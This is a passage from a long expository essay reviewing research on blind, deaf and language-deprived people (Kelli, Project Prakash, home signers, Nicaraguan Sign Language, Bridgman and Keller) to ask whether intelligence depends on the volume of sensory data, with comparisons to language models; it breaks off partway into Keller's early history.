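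A shortage of data would more naturally slow a child's learning than take away speech the child already has. Cass looked at two other explanations. All the affected children had disorders of the retina or optic nerve, and none had a purely mechanical problem such as cataracts, which suggests hidden brain involvement. But the retinal and optic nerve disorders also cause the worst sight, so the effects of brain involvement and poor sight can't be separated in this sample. Family troubles such as illness or marital breakdown appeared in the files of 60% of the affected children and 23% of the rest, though clinicians probably recorded more about families whose children were doing badly. Four of the eleven affected children made a partial recovery with extra support.

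Blindness slows some early learning. In *Functional vision and cognition in infants with congenital disorders*, Dale, Sakkalou and colleagues assessed 90 British infants at an average age of 13 months. Age and level of vision together accounted for 48% of the variation in how well the infants handled and understood objects. Those who at best could tell light from dark were furthest behind, especially if their condition also affected the brain. Sighted babies start grasping at things they see within about five months, but blind babies first have to learn that a sound means there is an object to reach for. Most can do this by the age of three. ACAMH's *How does parenting style affect development in infants with a visual impairment?* reports that a structured programme for families improved blind infants' understanding of objects and their spoken language. This suggests that the infants were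 behind partly because they lacked the right experience, which parents could supply through other senses.

Autism is much more common among blind children than sighted ones. A meta-analysis cited by Dale and colleagues estimates that 19% of people with visual impairment have autism, about 31 times the rate in the general population. In their own study, 11% of the fluent speakers met the criteria for autism, or 33% including borderline cases. Both rates rose as sight got worse, from 7% and 21% among children with moderate impairment to 33% and 89% among those with light perception at best. The last two figures appear to come from only nine children.

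Autism rates in other studies vary widely, partly because the studies include different diseases. *Visual Autism* cites Swedish rates from 36% for Leber congenital amaurosis to 70% for underdeveloped optic nerves. *Neurodevelopmental impairments in children with septo-optic dysplasia spectrum conditions* counts 65 cases among 187 children with a condition that can affect the brain as well as the optic nerves. The Transmitter's *Eyeing the connection between autism and vision* reports that 18 of 25 congenitally blind pupils at one school met the criteria for autism, compared with 1 of 13 whose blindness was partial or came later. For what appears to be the same group of 24 blind children without neurological damage, The Transmitter gives nine cases, while *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* gives 20.8%, which would be five.

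Some of this excess comes from the way clinicians diagnose autism. As Cass pointed out, the usual rating scales count not making eye contact, not pointing, rocking, and habitually touching or smelling things as symptoms, and a healthy blind child may show all of these. Dale and colleagues removed the items that depend most on vision and still found high rates, so the scales can't explain all of the excess.

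There is better evidence that the condition often differs from autism in sighted children. Hobson and Lee (2010), in *Reversible autism among congenitally blind children?*, followed up nine blind and seven sighted children eight years after all of them had met the criteria for autism. Only one of the blind children still met them, compared with all seven sighted children. A young blind child can't see what a parent is looking at or smiling about, and may take longer to learn to share attention by other means. For most of these children, the delay affected social life more than reasoning. It is still a real disadvantage of blindness, which people who say that blindness affects only vision tend to overlook.

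### Learning "look" and "see"

In their 1985 book *Language and Experience*, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described the best-known evidence that blind children can learn about vision from other people. Their main subject was Kelli, a girl blind since infancy. Her early words included "look" and "see", and by age three she spoke roughly as well as sighted children.

Landau and Gleitman tested what Kelli meant by these words. When they told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas blindfolded sighted three-year-olds tilted their faces upwards. When they told her to touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it. When they then said she could look at it, she ran her hands all over it. To her, "look" meant explore with the hands and "touch" meant only make contact. But she didn't think other people looked this way. She knew that her mother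 saw with her eyes, could see from a distance, and couldn't see something hidden behind a barrier. Kelli also came to understand that objects have colours but that she would have to ask a sighted person what they were.

To find out how she could have learned this, Landau and Gleitman analysed recordings of her mother's speech. The situations alone did not separate the verbs well. Her mother often said "look" when something was within reach, but she also said "hold" and "give" then. The verbs were much easier to tell apart when Landau and Gleitman also considered the sentences they appeared in. People say "look at this" and "see if it's there", but they don't say "hold at this" or "give if it's there". A child who notices such patterns can work out that "look" and "see" are about perceiving and finding out.

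Nativists and empiricists can both use this result. A nativist will say that Kelli must already have had a concept of perceiving to which she could attach the word. An empiricist will say that the sentence patterns are themselves rich data. Either way, a few years of ordinary family talk gave her most of what she needed to know about seeing, in far fewer bits than seeing would have taken.

A recent memory experiment suggests that the link between seeing and the hands may last into adulthood. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, had blind and sighted people memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", with their hands either at rest or behind their backs. Both groups recalled the "take" phrases less well with their hands behind their backs. Posture affected recall of the "see" phrases only in the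 blind group, who remembered them better with their hands behind their backs. This is odd, because if "see" simply meant "feel" to a blind person, that posture should have made recall worse.

### Knowing what things look like

Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested how much people born blind know about how animals look, including the many animals they have never touched. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), they compared 20 adults born blind with two sighted groups of 20 and 35. The participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them into groups by shape, skin texture and colour. They also picked the odd one out of three by shape, and chose which texture an animal had.

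Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on every property except colour. If blind people simply remembered what sighted people tell them, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour, because it is the easiest property to put into words. Sighted people describe colour readily and consistently, but most of them struggle to describe the shape of an animal.

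The mistakes suggested that blind participants instead worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal that flies can infer that it has fur and is shaped something like a bird. But they can't infer in the same way that polar bears are white and grizzlies brown, unless they also know about snow and camouflage. Xie and Alanwar draw a parallel with language models, which also have to learn what things look like from text.

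In a follow-up, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and two colleagues asked blind and sighted people about the colours of objects and the reasons for them. Blind people were less likely to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. But both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs are likely to share a colour, while two cars need not. They also gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign has to be noticed, and reasoned in the same way about objects invented for the experiment, which they could not have seen or heard about before. These results are nearly the reverse of what John Locke and other philosophers had supposed, which was that a blind person might memorise facts about colour without understanding it.

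The facts about colour that blind people miss amount to little data. English has eleven basic colour words, so naming an object's main colour takes at most about 3.5 bits, and a thousand such facts would fit in half a kilobyte. Sighted people know a great deal more by sight, including thousands of faces. But when a blind person does poorly on a question about colour, the cause is a missing fact rather than weak reasoning.

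### What becomes of the visual cortex

When the brain receives no signals from the eyes, the part that would have processed them does other work. *Using structural and functional brain imaging to uncover how the brain adapts* describes how this was discovered. In 1990, a team led by Claude Veraart found that the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, used more energy in people born blind than in sighted people with their eyes closed. Later in the decade, Norihiro Sadato's team scanned blind people as they read Braille and saw strong activity in the same region.

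Brain scans show where activity occurs, but that activity might be a side effect. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the visual cortex while people identified letters by touch. The pulses caused more errors in people blind from an early age but not in sighted people. In a separate case, a woman blind from birth was a skilled Braille reader until strokes damaged her occipital cortex on both sides. Afterwards she could still feel the dots but could no longer read them.

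The visual cortex of blind people also responds to spoken language, and more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. Arcos and colleagues review evidence that it is active when blind people retrieve words from memory, and that those with stronger responses there remember words better. Some parts respond more to sentences and others more to arithmetic, even within the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes normally arrive first. *Resting state functional connectivity in early blind humans* reports that in people blind from early life, activity in the visual cortex is unusually closely linked with that in frontal areas involved in memory and language. These findings don't prove that the extra cortex causes the better memory, and Arcos and colleagues note that some tasks activate the visual cortex without any improvement in performance.

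If tissue that evolved for sight can take part in grammar and algebra, then much of the cortex may learn in a similar way from whatever input it receives. People who think a single general algorithm could match human intelligence often cite results like these. If the cortex does work this way, blindness removes visual data but leaves the visual cortex available for other learning, so a person born blind is more like a full-sized network trained on less data than like a smaller network.

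But some of the visual cortex's organisation develops without sight. In sighted people, the visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, with neighbouring points in the scene represented by neighbouring patches of cortex. Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues found in 2015 that in people born blind, the pattern of connections between visual areas still follows this map. The area that specialises in printed words in sighted readers responds to Braille in blind readers. In a 2020 study, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues gave people born blind 3D-printed models to feel, and an area close to the usual face area responded more to faces than to other objects. The most likely source of these patterns is the wiring laid down before birth, which determines which distant regions each patch of cortex can exchange signals with.

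Tamar Makin and John Krakauer made a stronger objection in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). They argue that in blind people, experience has strengthened abilities that everyone's visual cortex already has in weaker form, rather than creating new ones. If they are right, these findings are poor evidence that cortex can learn anything it receives. Scans can't easily resolve the dispute, because a faint response in sighted people could reflect a dormant ability or just activity passed on from elsewhere in the brain.

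### Children who gain sight late

Pawan Sinha, a neuroscientist at MIT, started Project Prakash to find and treat children in India with curable blindness, mostly from dense cataracts present from birth. (*Prakash* is Sanskrit for "light".) Children in richer countries usually have such cataracts removed as babies. Some of the children in India had waited ten years or more, so Sinha could observe what a developed mind does with vision when it first gets it.

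In 1688 William Molyneux asked Locke whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them at once by sight after gaining sight. Richard Held, Sinha and colleagues (2011) tested this with five patients aged 8 to 17, within two days of surgery to give them sight. They made 20 pairs of solid shapes, like toy building pieces, large enough to see with poor eyesight. Each child examined one shape and then had to choose it from a pair. The children chose correctly 98% of the time when they felt both the first shape and the pair, and 92% of the time when they saw both. When they felt the first shape and then had to choose by sight, they were correct 58% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

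So the answer to Molyneux's question seems to be no. The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the children might have matched one sight to another by simple features, such as edges or corners, without yet seeing the shapes as solid. In that case, they may have failed the crossed test because their vision was too undeveloped, and the test would provide little evidence about any link between the senses.

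The children learned quickly. At least one was well above chance five days after gaining sight. At the data rate for normal eyes, five days of sight provides at most about 350 gigabytes, roughly a thousandth of what a sighted child receives by age 12. Whatever made this possible, the children did not need a whole childhood of visual data. They had known about shapes through touch for years and only needed to connect that knowledge with what they saw.

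Some visual abilities seem to need no learning. Tapan Gandhi, Sinha and colleagues (2015) showed nine newly sighted children two illusions in which lines of equal length look unequal because of the marks around them. The children were fooled within two days of surgery. This suggests that the illusions come from something basic in the visual system that developed without visual experience, rather than from years of looking at corners, roads and other scenes in perspective, as many psychologists had thought.

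Other abilities come slowly. At first, newly sighted people tend to see a picture as a patchwork and mistake overlaps and shadows for separate objects. Movement helps, because parts that move together belong to the same object, and patients whom Sinha's team followed for months learned to pick out objects in still pictures as well. Sharpness of vision and the ability to tell faces apart usually stay well below normal, although the children learn to distinguish faces from other things.

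*From Degraded Inputs to Robust Sensory Cognition* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Sinha's group, offers an explanation for some of the lasting problems. A newborn's sight is blurred and poor in colour, and improves over months. A child who gains sight at ten skips much of this stage because their retina and brain have gone on maturing. The paper proposes that early blur helps because a learner who can't see fine detail has to rely on the overall arrangement of a scene. The children who missed this stage have particular trouble combining information across a wide area and recognising things under changed conditions.

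To test the idea, Vogelsang and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on images. Networks that never received degraded images developed similar weaknesses, and those that received images in roughly the order a baby does were more robust. The same group had earlier found a matching result in people, with newly sighted children losing much more accuracy than other children when the colour was removed from pictures. The simulations can't show that the brain works this way, and the newly sighted children also differed from the others in having had hardly any patterned vision for years. Still, if the order of the data matters this much, the number of terabytes a child receives is an incomplete measure of how useful the data is.

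Most adults blind from birth never receive images, even later in life, yet those with undamaged brains can still match sighted adults of the same education in vocabulary and verbal reasoning. Their non-verbal reasoning has not been measured as thoroughly, and some children with little or no sight have serious difficulties whose cause is uncertain. But the results are hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence grows with the amount of sensory data. People can lack vision, the largest source of such data, without a general loss of intelligence, at least if they have touch, hearing and, above all, full access to a language.

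## People born deaf, with and without early language

People born blind nearly always grow up with a full language because they can hear it, but people born deaf may not. A deaf child whose parents sign has a language from birth, while a deaf child in a hearing family that doesn't sign may have none for years, or ever. Both are deaf, so comparing them helps separate the effects of lacking sound from those of lacking language.

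Most deaf children are at risk of missing early language. *The impact of early language exposure on the neural system supporting language* reports that 90–95% of them have hearing parents. Few of these parents know a sign language when the child is born, and few become fluent later. Lip-reading gives only limited access to speech because many speech movements are hidden inside the mouth. Hearing aids help, as do cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly, but neither conveys speech as clearly as a normal ear. Many deaf children therefore lack full access to any language in early childhood (Nielson and Mayberry, 2025, *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition*). This is known as language deprivation.

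### Deaf children of signing parents

Sign languages such as American Sign Language (ASL) and British Sign Language (BSL) have their own vocabulary and grammar, distinct from those of English. Native signers are children who learn a sign language from birth from deaf parents. Research reviewed in *Early visual language skills affect the trajectory of literacy gains* finds that they develop articulation, vocabulary and grammar along much the same course as hearing children learning to speak. They don't consistently read better than other deaf children, though in both groups good signers tend to read better than poor ones.

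The largest collection of IQ results is in the psychologist Jeffery Braden's 1994 book *Deafness, Deprivation, and IQ*, which pooled several hundred studies. On non-verbal tests, deaf people averaged in the high 90s, compared with the hearing average of 100. On verbal tests they averaged about 15 points lower, but this is hard to interpret because these tests mostly measure knowledge of English or another spoken language. Deaf children of deaf parents scored above the hearing average on the non-verbal tests. Later results are more mixed. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* cites a systematic review that concluded deaf children may score lower on IQ tests in general, but adds that studies often find no gap when they look at non-verbal tests separately.

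*Deaf children's non-verbal working memory is impacted by their language experience* (Marshall, Jones and colleagues, 2015) compared native signers with deaf children who learned BSL later, at just under three on average. All were aged 6 to 11, and none had a known learning difficulty. On a test of completing visual patterns, the eight native signers averaged the equivalent of an IQ of 118, the 28 hearing children 109, and the 19 later signers 97. Eight children are too few to show that native signers are cleverer than hearing children, but their scores give no hint that deafness lowers this kind of reasoning.

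The gap between the two deaf groups is harder to explain. Deaf children of deaf parents have usually inherited their deafness, and many of the genes responsible affect only the ear. Deafness in a hearing family more often comes from an infection or a premature birth, which can also harm the brain. *Identifying Developmental Language Disorder in Deaf Children with Cochlear Implants* notes that low non-verbal IQ is more common among deaf children than hearing ones, especially if their parents hear and their deafness is not hereditary. Harm to the brain could therefore account for some of the 21-point difference.

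Marshall and colleagues also tested working memory with tasks that required only pointing. On the two hardest, the native signers and the hearing children did about equally well, and the later signers did worse than both. The native signers were deaf too, so a lack of sound doesn't seem to explain the gap. Vocabulary predicted the children's scores even after the team allowed for age and non-verbal reasoning, which makes hidden brain damage a less likely explanation. *Nonverbal Executive Function is Mediated by Language*, a study of 108 deaf children, also traces differences in attention control and planning to language.

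Early language makes an even larger difference to how well deaf children understand other people's beliefs. By about the age of four, most hearing children understand that a person can believe something false and act on it. *Signposts to Development* (Woolfe, Want and Siegal, 2002) tested this understanding with pictures. In one, a boy is fishing and thinks he has caught a fish. The child being tested lifts a flap of reeds, sees that the boy has hooked a boot, and then chooses a picture for the boy's thought bubble. A child who doesn't understand false belief chooses the boot.

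| | Children | Average age | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf native signers | 19 | 5 years 11 months | 1.42 |
| Deaf late signers | 32 | 6 years 10 months | 0.34 |
| Hearing four-year-olds | 20 | 4 years 4 months | 1.30 |
| Hearing three-year-olds | 20 | 3 years 7 months | 0.35 |

The late signers, who had learned BSL mainly outside the family, scored like hearing children about half their age. A deaf native signer ran the test in BSL and the children answered by pointing, so they needed little language to take part. Woolfe and colleagues then compared 12 native and 12 late signers who had similar spatial reasoning scores and did about equally well for their age on a BSL grammar test. The gap grew, with native signers scoring 1.58 and late signers 0.17, though the native signers were a year younger. Current skill in BSL therefore doesn't explain the gap. The researchers attribute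 it to the native signers having had conversations about what people think and want since they were very small.

Deaf children who rely on speech show a similar pattern. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which hearing children averaged 2.4 out of 3 on a false-belief task, compared with 1.6 for children with cochlear implants and 0.4 for children with hearing aids. The groups did not differ significantly in non-verbal IQ, and children with better language did better on the task.

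### How much language a signing child sees

Counting signs as if they were words would understate how much language signers take in, so a low count only weakly supports Patel's claim that deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens. In 1972 the linguists Ursula Bellugi and Susan Fischer asked hearing people who had grown up with deaf parents, and were fluent in both ASL and English, to tell the same story in each language. The participants produced roughly twice as many words per second as signs. But they took about the same time to express each proposition, because a single sign can show at once who did something, to whom and in what manner. Similarly, people speak some spoken languages much faster than others but convey information at about the same rate.

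So half as many signs need not mean half as much content. Patel's 2,000 words an hour is about 13 minutes of continuous speech in each hour, or three and a half hours over a 16-hour day. A deaf child who watched signing for three and a half hours a day would see around 100 million signs by 18, and would learn about as much from them as a hearing child learns from 200 million words. Reading for an hour a day for ten years would add 52 million words, at the average of 238 words a minute that Xie and Alanwar give for adults reading non-fiction.

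It is uncertain whether native signers see that much. A hearing child overhears conversations while playing, but a deaf child has to be looking at the signer, and there may be nobody signing outside the home. There seem to be no day-long counts of signing to compare with the recordings made in hearing homes. But hearing people's totals also vary widely, and Xie and Alanwar put them at anywhere from 30 million to 400 million words by age 20. A native signer could get a third of Patel's figure and still be well within that range.

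Patel is therefore probably wrong that the deaf people who develop best do so with far less language than everyone else. Only those with no accessible language certainly receive far less, and some of them are harmed. This hardly affects the comparison with machines, though. If the right human figure were 50 million tokens, the ratio would rise from 200,000 to 800,000.

### Learning a first language late

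One lasting effect of language deprivation is on grammar. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* describes a study of 30 deaf adults, aged 35 to 70, who had used ASL daily for at least 30 years. Nearly all of them understood basic word order. But those who had first met ASL after the age of 12 had trouble with changes to a sign's form that alter its meaning. They left out required parts, used whole signs as frozen units, and were inconsistent from one test item to the next. Even people who had started at ages four to six, when they entered a school for the deaf, scored lower on these items than people who had signed from birth.

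The difficulty of learning any language after childhood doesn't fully explain this, because early experience of a language, even a spoken one, makes it easier to learn a signed one later. Rachel Mayberry showed this in 1993 with 36 deaf signers. Twenty-seven were born deaf and had learned ASL as their first language at various ages. The other nine were born hearing, learned English normally, lost their hearing in late childhood, and only then learned ASL. These nine recalled long ASL sentences better than people who had learned ASL as a first language at the same age. The late first-language learners could copy the movements well enough, but were worse at identifying the signs and remembering what the sentence meant.

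The results for BSL are consistent with this. Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012), in *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, asked deaf adults whether BSL sentences were grammatical. Accuracy fell with each year's delay in learning BSL up to about the age of eight, after allowing for non-verbal IQ and English reading. It did not fall further among people who had started after eight, apparently because they already had English as a first language. *Argument ordering in simple sentences* reports that late first-language learners of ASL, who lack such a foundation, have difficulty even in simple sentences with the word order that shows who did what to whom.

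A hearing five-year-old has mastered most of English grammar from at most a few tens of millions of words. The ASL signers who started after 12 must have seen considerably more language than that in 30 years of daily signing. As with the children who gained sight late, the age at which a person receives the data matters as well as the amount.

### Home signers

Deaf children who have no sign language available invent gestures to communicate with their families. Linguists call this home sign. Adult home signers in Nicaragua put their gestures in regular orders, consistently mark the subject of a sentence, and systematically change the shape of a gesture to change its meaning. But their relatives generally pick up only part of the system and never use it with each other.

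Home signers can do many other things without language. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues studied four home signers in their twenties who had never attended school regularly. All four had paid jobs and hearing friends. They could mentally rotate shapes as well as their hearing siblings and friends. They recognised coins and notes, and three could reliably compare their values, judging, for example, whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note.

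Spaepen and colleagues asked whether people can work out exact numbers without words for them. Some Amazonian peoples have no words for large exact numbers and don't match large sets exactly, but they also have little need to. Home signers, by contrast, live among people who count all the time.

The researchers showed the home signers cards with up to 20 items and asked how many there were. The home signers were always right for one, two and three. Above three, with as much time as they liked, they held up the right number of fingers 44% of the time and were usually close when wrong. They also had to match sets, for instance by putting out the same number of poker chips as the experimenter or returning the same number of knocks on the fist. For sets larger than three, they were right 33% of the time. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school scored 91%, and two deaf Americans fluent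 in ASL scored 94%.

The two comparison groups were small, but the unschooled hearing people and the deaf ASL signers both did well, so neither a lack of schooling nor deafness can be the whole cause. It also seems unlikely that the home signers misunderstood the instructions, because the experimenter, who knew no sign language, had used the same gestures to explain the tasks to the ASL signers. In another task, she put objects in a box, held up that number of fingers, and then sometimes added or removed objects. The home signers changed their answer whenever the number had changed, and nearly always in the right direction, so they understood that a set has an exact size, even though they had no reliable way of finding it.

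When the cards appeared for only a second or two, nobody had time to count, and the home signers (31% right) did about as well as the unschooled hearing people (34%). The home signers lacked a counting routine. They sometimes matched fingers to objects they could see, but none of them did this with the knocks, where it would have helped most. Spaepen and colleagues caution that tally marks or an abacus might also provide such a routine, without a language.

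The English words for one to twenty take about 130 characters to write out. Learning to count takes much more data than that, because a child needs to hear the words many times and see someone point at things while saying them. But each home signer had received over 400 terabytes of visual data by the age of 20, at the rates estimated for the optic nerve. That included years of watching people count, and they still had not learned to count.

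The evidence on small numbers is less settled. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf children who learned language late are worse at keeping track of up to three objects. Babies and many animals can do this, so it should not need language. Adult home signers also have little trouble with sets this small, so the children may only be delayed.

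Spatial reasoning also suffers. In *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition*, Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues (2013) showed short films to five home-signing children in Istanbul, aged four to five on average. In one film, a man carries a chicken and puts it on some scaffolding. The children gestured about the movement but not about one thing ending up on or in another, which hearing Turkish children can express by age four. A new group of home signers then had to use the position of an object in one set-up to find the corresponding position in another. They did significantly worse than hearing children matched to them on a different spatial test. Gentner and colleagues also describe a 13-year-old who had emigrated to the United States without any language. He could show with his fingers how many objects were in a picture, but not that a cat was on top of a dog, and in another task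 he couldn't find his way after being disoriented.

The best-known account of a person who reached adulthood without language is *A Man Without Words*, an anecdotal book by the interpreter Susan Schaller. She met a deaf Mexican man, whom she calls Ildefonso, in a class in Los Angeles. He was 27 and had no language, but he had crossed a border, found work and looked after himself. For days he only copied Schaller's signs. Then she began to teach an imaginary pupil while he watched, and he suddenly grasped that the sign for "cat" stood for something. After this he wanted the names of everything in the room. He learned simple arithmetic quickly, but dates and other conventions of time took him much longer. Schaller gave no standard tests, and nobody recorded what he had understood before he learned language, so the account can't show how much he could reason without it. Like the studies of home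 signers, though, it suggests that he could reason quite a lot.

### Nicaraguan Sign Language

Until the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had few chances to meet each other. Then the government opened special schools, where teachers taught Spanish and lip-reading with little success. In the playground and on the bus, the pupils pooled the gestures they had used at home and turned them into a new language. Linguists call these pupils the first cohort. The children who arrived in the 1980s, the second cohort, learned the language from them and made it richer and more regular.

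Both cohorts were deaf, grew up in the same country, and began signing at about the same age, but the first cohort learned a much simpler language. Comparing them is better than comparing deaf children of deaf parents with deaf children of hearing parents, because there is no obvious reason for the causes of deafness to differ between the cohorts.

Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition*, tested members of both cohorts as adults. According to National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought*, the researchers took each person into a small room with one red wall, hid a token in a corner, then blindfolded the person and spun them until they lost their bearings. The person then had to say where the token was. The second test used a tabletop model of a room, and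 the researchers rotated the model instead of spinning the person.

The second cohort did better on both tests, although the first had about ten more years of experience. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers Find Language Helps People Solve Spatial Problems* (2010), the second cohort did as well as average college students, while the first did worse than the students but better than children. First-cohort signers had no consistent way of saying "left of", and the people who marked left and right most consistently did best in the full-sized room. In the rotated model, those who most consistently signed which object was the reference point did best. If the first cohort had done worse only because of poorer schooling or health, one wouldn't expect performance on each test to be related to a different language skill.

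Language may not matter for every spatial task. *Late sign language exposure* reports that starting to sign late did not change the relation between how deaf children and adults describe positions and how well they remember them.

Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas had earlier given both cohorts a false-belief task that needed little language. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), they report that adults who had learned the early form of the language used few signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking, and failed the task. Over the next two years, some of them learned more of these signs and did better on the task. This is good evidence that language helped cause the improvement, because the same people changed, at an age when their brains were no longer maturing much.

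*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) extended the comparison to people with no shared language. In one test, each person chose the plate of cookies that looked best out of three, the one with four cookies, and then discovered that those four were ceramic. The person then predicted which plate a newcomer would choose, and earned money for being right. Another test used a matchbox that turned out to contain a key. In a test that did not involve beliefs, the person had to say what a face-down photograph would show after the photographed object had been replaced by another.

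| | Home signers (4) | First cohort (6) | Unschooled Spanish speakers (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average years of school | 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Passed the photograph test | 4 | 6 | 7 of 7 tested |
| Passed the cookie test | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Passed the matchbox test | 0 | 1 | 3 |

All four home signers predicted that the newcomer would choose the plate with two real cookies, as someone who knew the secret would, so their failure was not a matter of memory or guessing. They could also say what another person sees from across a table. But four people is a very small sample, and half of the hearing adults failed the cookie test despite having spoken Spanish all their lives. If home signers were as likely to pass as the Spanish speakers, all four would fail the cookie test about 6% of the time and the matchbox test about 15% of the time. Schooling, or practice with strangers and their puzzles, evidently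 matters a good deal on these tests.

Tests like this may also underestimate people's understanding of other minds. Morgan and Kegl, in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, studied 22 deaf people from Nicaragua's Atlantic coast. Half had been exposed to the language by age ten and half later, and none had a deficit in non-verbal intelligence. The early learners did better when tested on false belief, but the late learners could also describe what characters thought and felt when retelling a cartoon about a man tempted to keep money he had found. A home signer who keeps a job and gets on with friends must have some grasp of what other people want and intend, even if they fail a false-belief test.

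### Bits and content

Language makes up a tiny part of the data a child receives. At 2,000 words an hour, a hearing child has heard about 110 million words by the age of 12. Those words amount to about 70 megabytes if each character carries one bit, or about 220 megabytes at the measured information rate of speech, 39 bits per second. Even the larger figure is less than a millionth of the 280 terabytes that Zimmermann's estimates imply all the senses deliver by that age.

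| What is missing | Data lost by age 12 | What people without brain damage tend to show |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 250 terabytes | Ordinary vocabulary and verbal reasoning, weaker results on some spatial tasks |
| Hearing, with a sign language from birth | 2.5 terabytes | Ordinary or better non-verbal reasoning, ordinary language and understanding of beliefs |
| Any accessible language | 70–220 megabytes | Lasting trouble with grammar and exact number, and with some tasks about space and beliefs |

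Losing language seems to do more measurable harm than losing sight, though it removes about a millionth as much data. The comparison is uncertain because nobody has given all of these groups the same tests, and some blind children have developmental setbacks as serious as any in the table. But if the volume of data were a good guide to what a child can learn from it, losing language would have an effect far too small to notice.

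A better guide is whether the child could have learned the same thing another way. A blind child can learn the shape of a cup by touch and the color of polar bears by asking. A deaf child can see that things fall, that people get angry and that a bigger pile has more in it. But people invented counting and passed it on, and a child who is never taught it is unlikely to reinvent it. The same may be true of a consistent way to say "left of the red wall". Such inventions may have taken many generations to produce, even though they take few bits to pass on.

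This gives some support to both sides of the dispute over sensory data. LeCun's claim that young children learn about the physical world without language fits home signers well, since they handle objects, money and spatial rotation with hardly any language. There is also no good evidence that language deprivation makes people worse at solving visual puzzles. Language deprivation mostly damages specific skills, including several that schools, employers and IQ tests depend on. But home signers have more visual data than any blind person, and that data does not give them those skills.

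A deaf child without language also loses teaching and company, and these losses may matter more than the lack of language itself. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* followed a Nicaraguan home signer called Julio from age 7 to 12. Apart from his grandmother, his hearing family did not engage with him much, and he missed about two years of school. If Julio had trouble counting, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was a lack of language, teaching or company.

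But the studies with better comparisons don't support the simplest form of the reply. The unschooled Spanish speakers had no more formal teaching than the home signers, yet could match large sets almost perfectly. The adult home signers had family, friends and workmates. The first cohort in Nicaragua had company and, on average, ten years of school, but did worse at finding the hidden token than people who had learned a richer version of the same language.

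Most of what teachers and companions give a child reaches the child through language. A more serious version of the reply is that the words have to come from someone who is responding to the child, so counting them as data would be misleading. A case that Jacqueline Sachs and colleagues described in 1981 gives this some support. Jim, a hearing boy whose deaf parents did not sign to him, had heard English mainly from television. Before he was four he had learned some words from it, but his sentences were oddly built and well behind those of other children his age. They improved quickly once an adult began talking with him regularly. But Jim is only one child, and a few hours of television a day may have given him less speech than other children hear.

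## Helen Keller, Laura Bridgman and others who lost both senses early

A blind child can hear language and a deaf child can see it, but a child who loses both senses has to learn it by touch. Laura Bridgman and Helen Keller both lost their sight and hearing at around age two, went about five years with little or no language, and then learned English this way. Turing cited Keller in 1950, and people who doubt that intelligence needs much sensory data still cite her. How much her case supports their view depends on what she had learned before her illness and how much language she was exposed to afterwards.

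### Laura Bridgman

Bridgman caught scarlet fever at two. According to the American Foundation for the Blind's *The Loneliest People*, the illness left her blind, deaf and unable to speak, with almost no sense of smell. Most two-year-olds have begun to talk, so she had probably learned some words and lost them.

Samuel Gridley Howe, who ran a school for the blind in Boston, met Laura Bridgman in 1837, when she was seven, and persuaded her parents to let him teach her. He attached labels with raised lettering to a few common objects, and she learned to match each label to its object. Howe thought this took only imitation and memory, and compared it to teaching tricks to a clever dog. He then gave her separate metal letters, which she learned to arrange into the words she knew. By Howe's account, she suddenly understood that she could make a sign for anything in her mind and show it to someone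 else.

Picking out metal letters was slow, so she moved on to the manual alphabet, in which each letter is a different finger position. She felt the letters with her hand and spelled her answers back. She also learned to read raised print, write with a pencil along a grooved board, do simple arithmetic and sew.

Howe was not a neutral witness, because a sudden awakening suited his belief that an immortal soul separates people from animals. He later challenged Darwin's supporters to get an ape to do what Bridgman had done. Bridgman's later achievements were more modest. She became an expert at fingerspelling, but the journals she kept as an adult are in childish English. Two attempts to return her to her family failed, and she lived at the school until she died in 1889, before intelligence tests existed.

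### Helen Keller

Keller lost her sight and hearing to a fever in February 1882, at 19 months. Her family later told her, as she wrote in *The Story of My Life* (1903), that she could say "How d'ye" at six months, though this is so early that someone may have misremembered the age. They also told her that before the illness she said "tea" and "water", copied whatever she saw people do, and walked on her first birthday. After the illness she stopped speaking, except for the sound "wah-wah", which she kept using for water until she learned to spell the word five years later.

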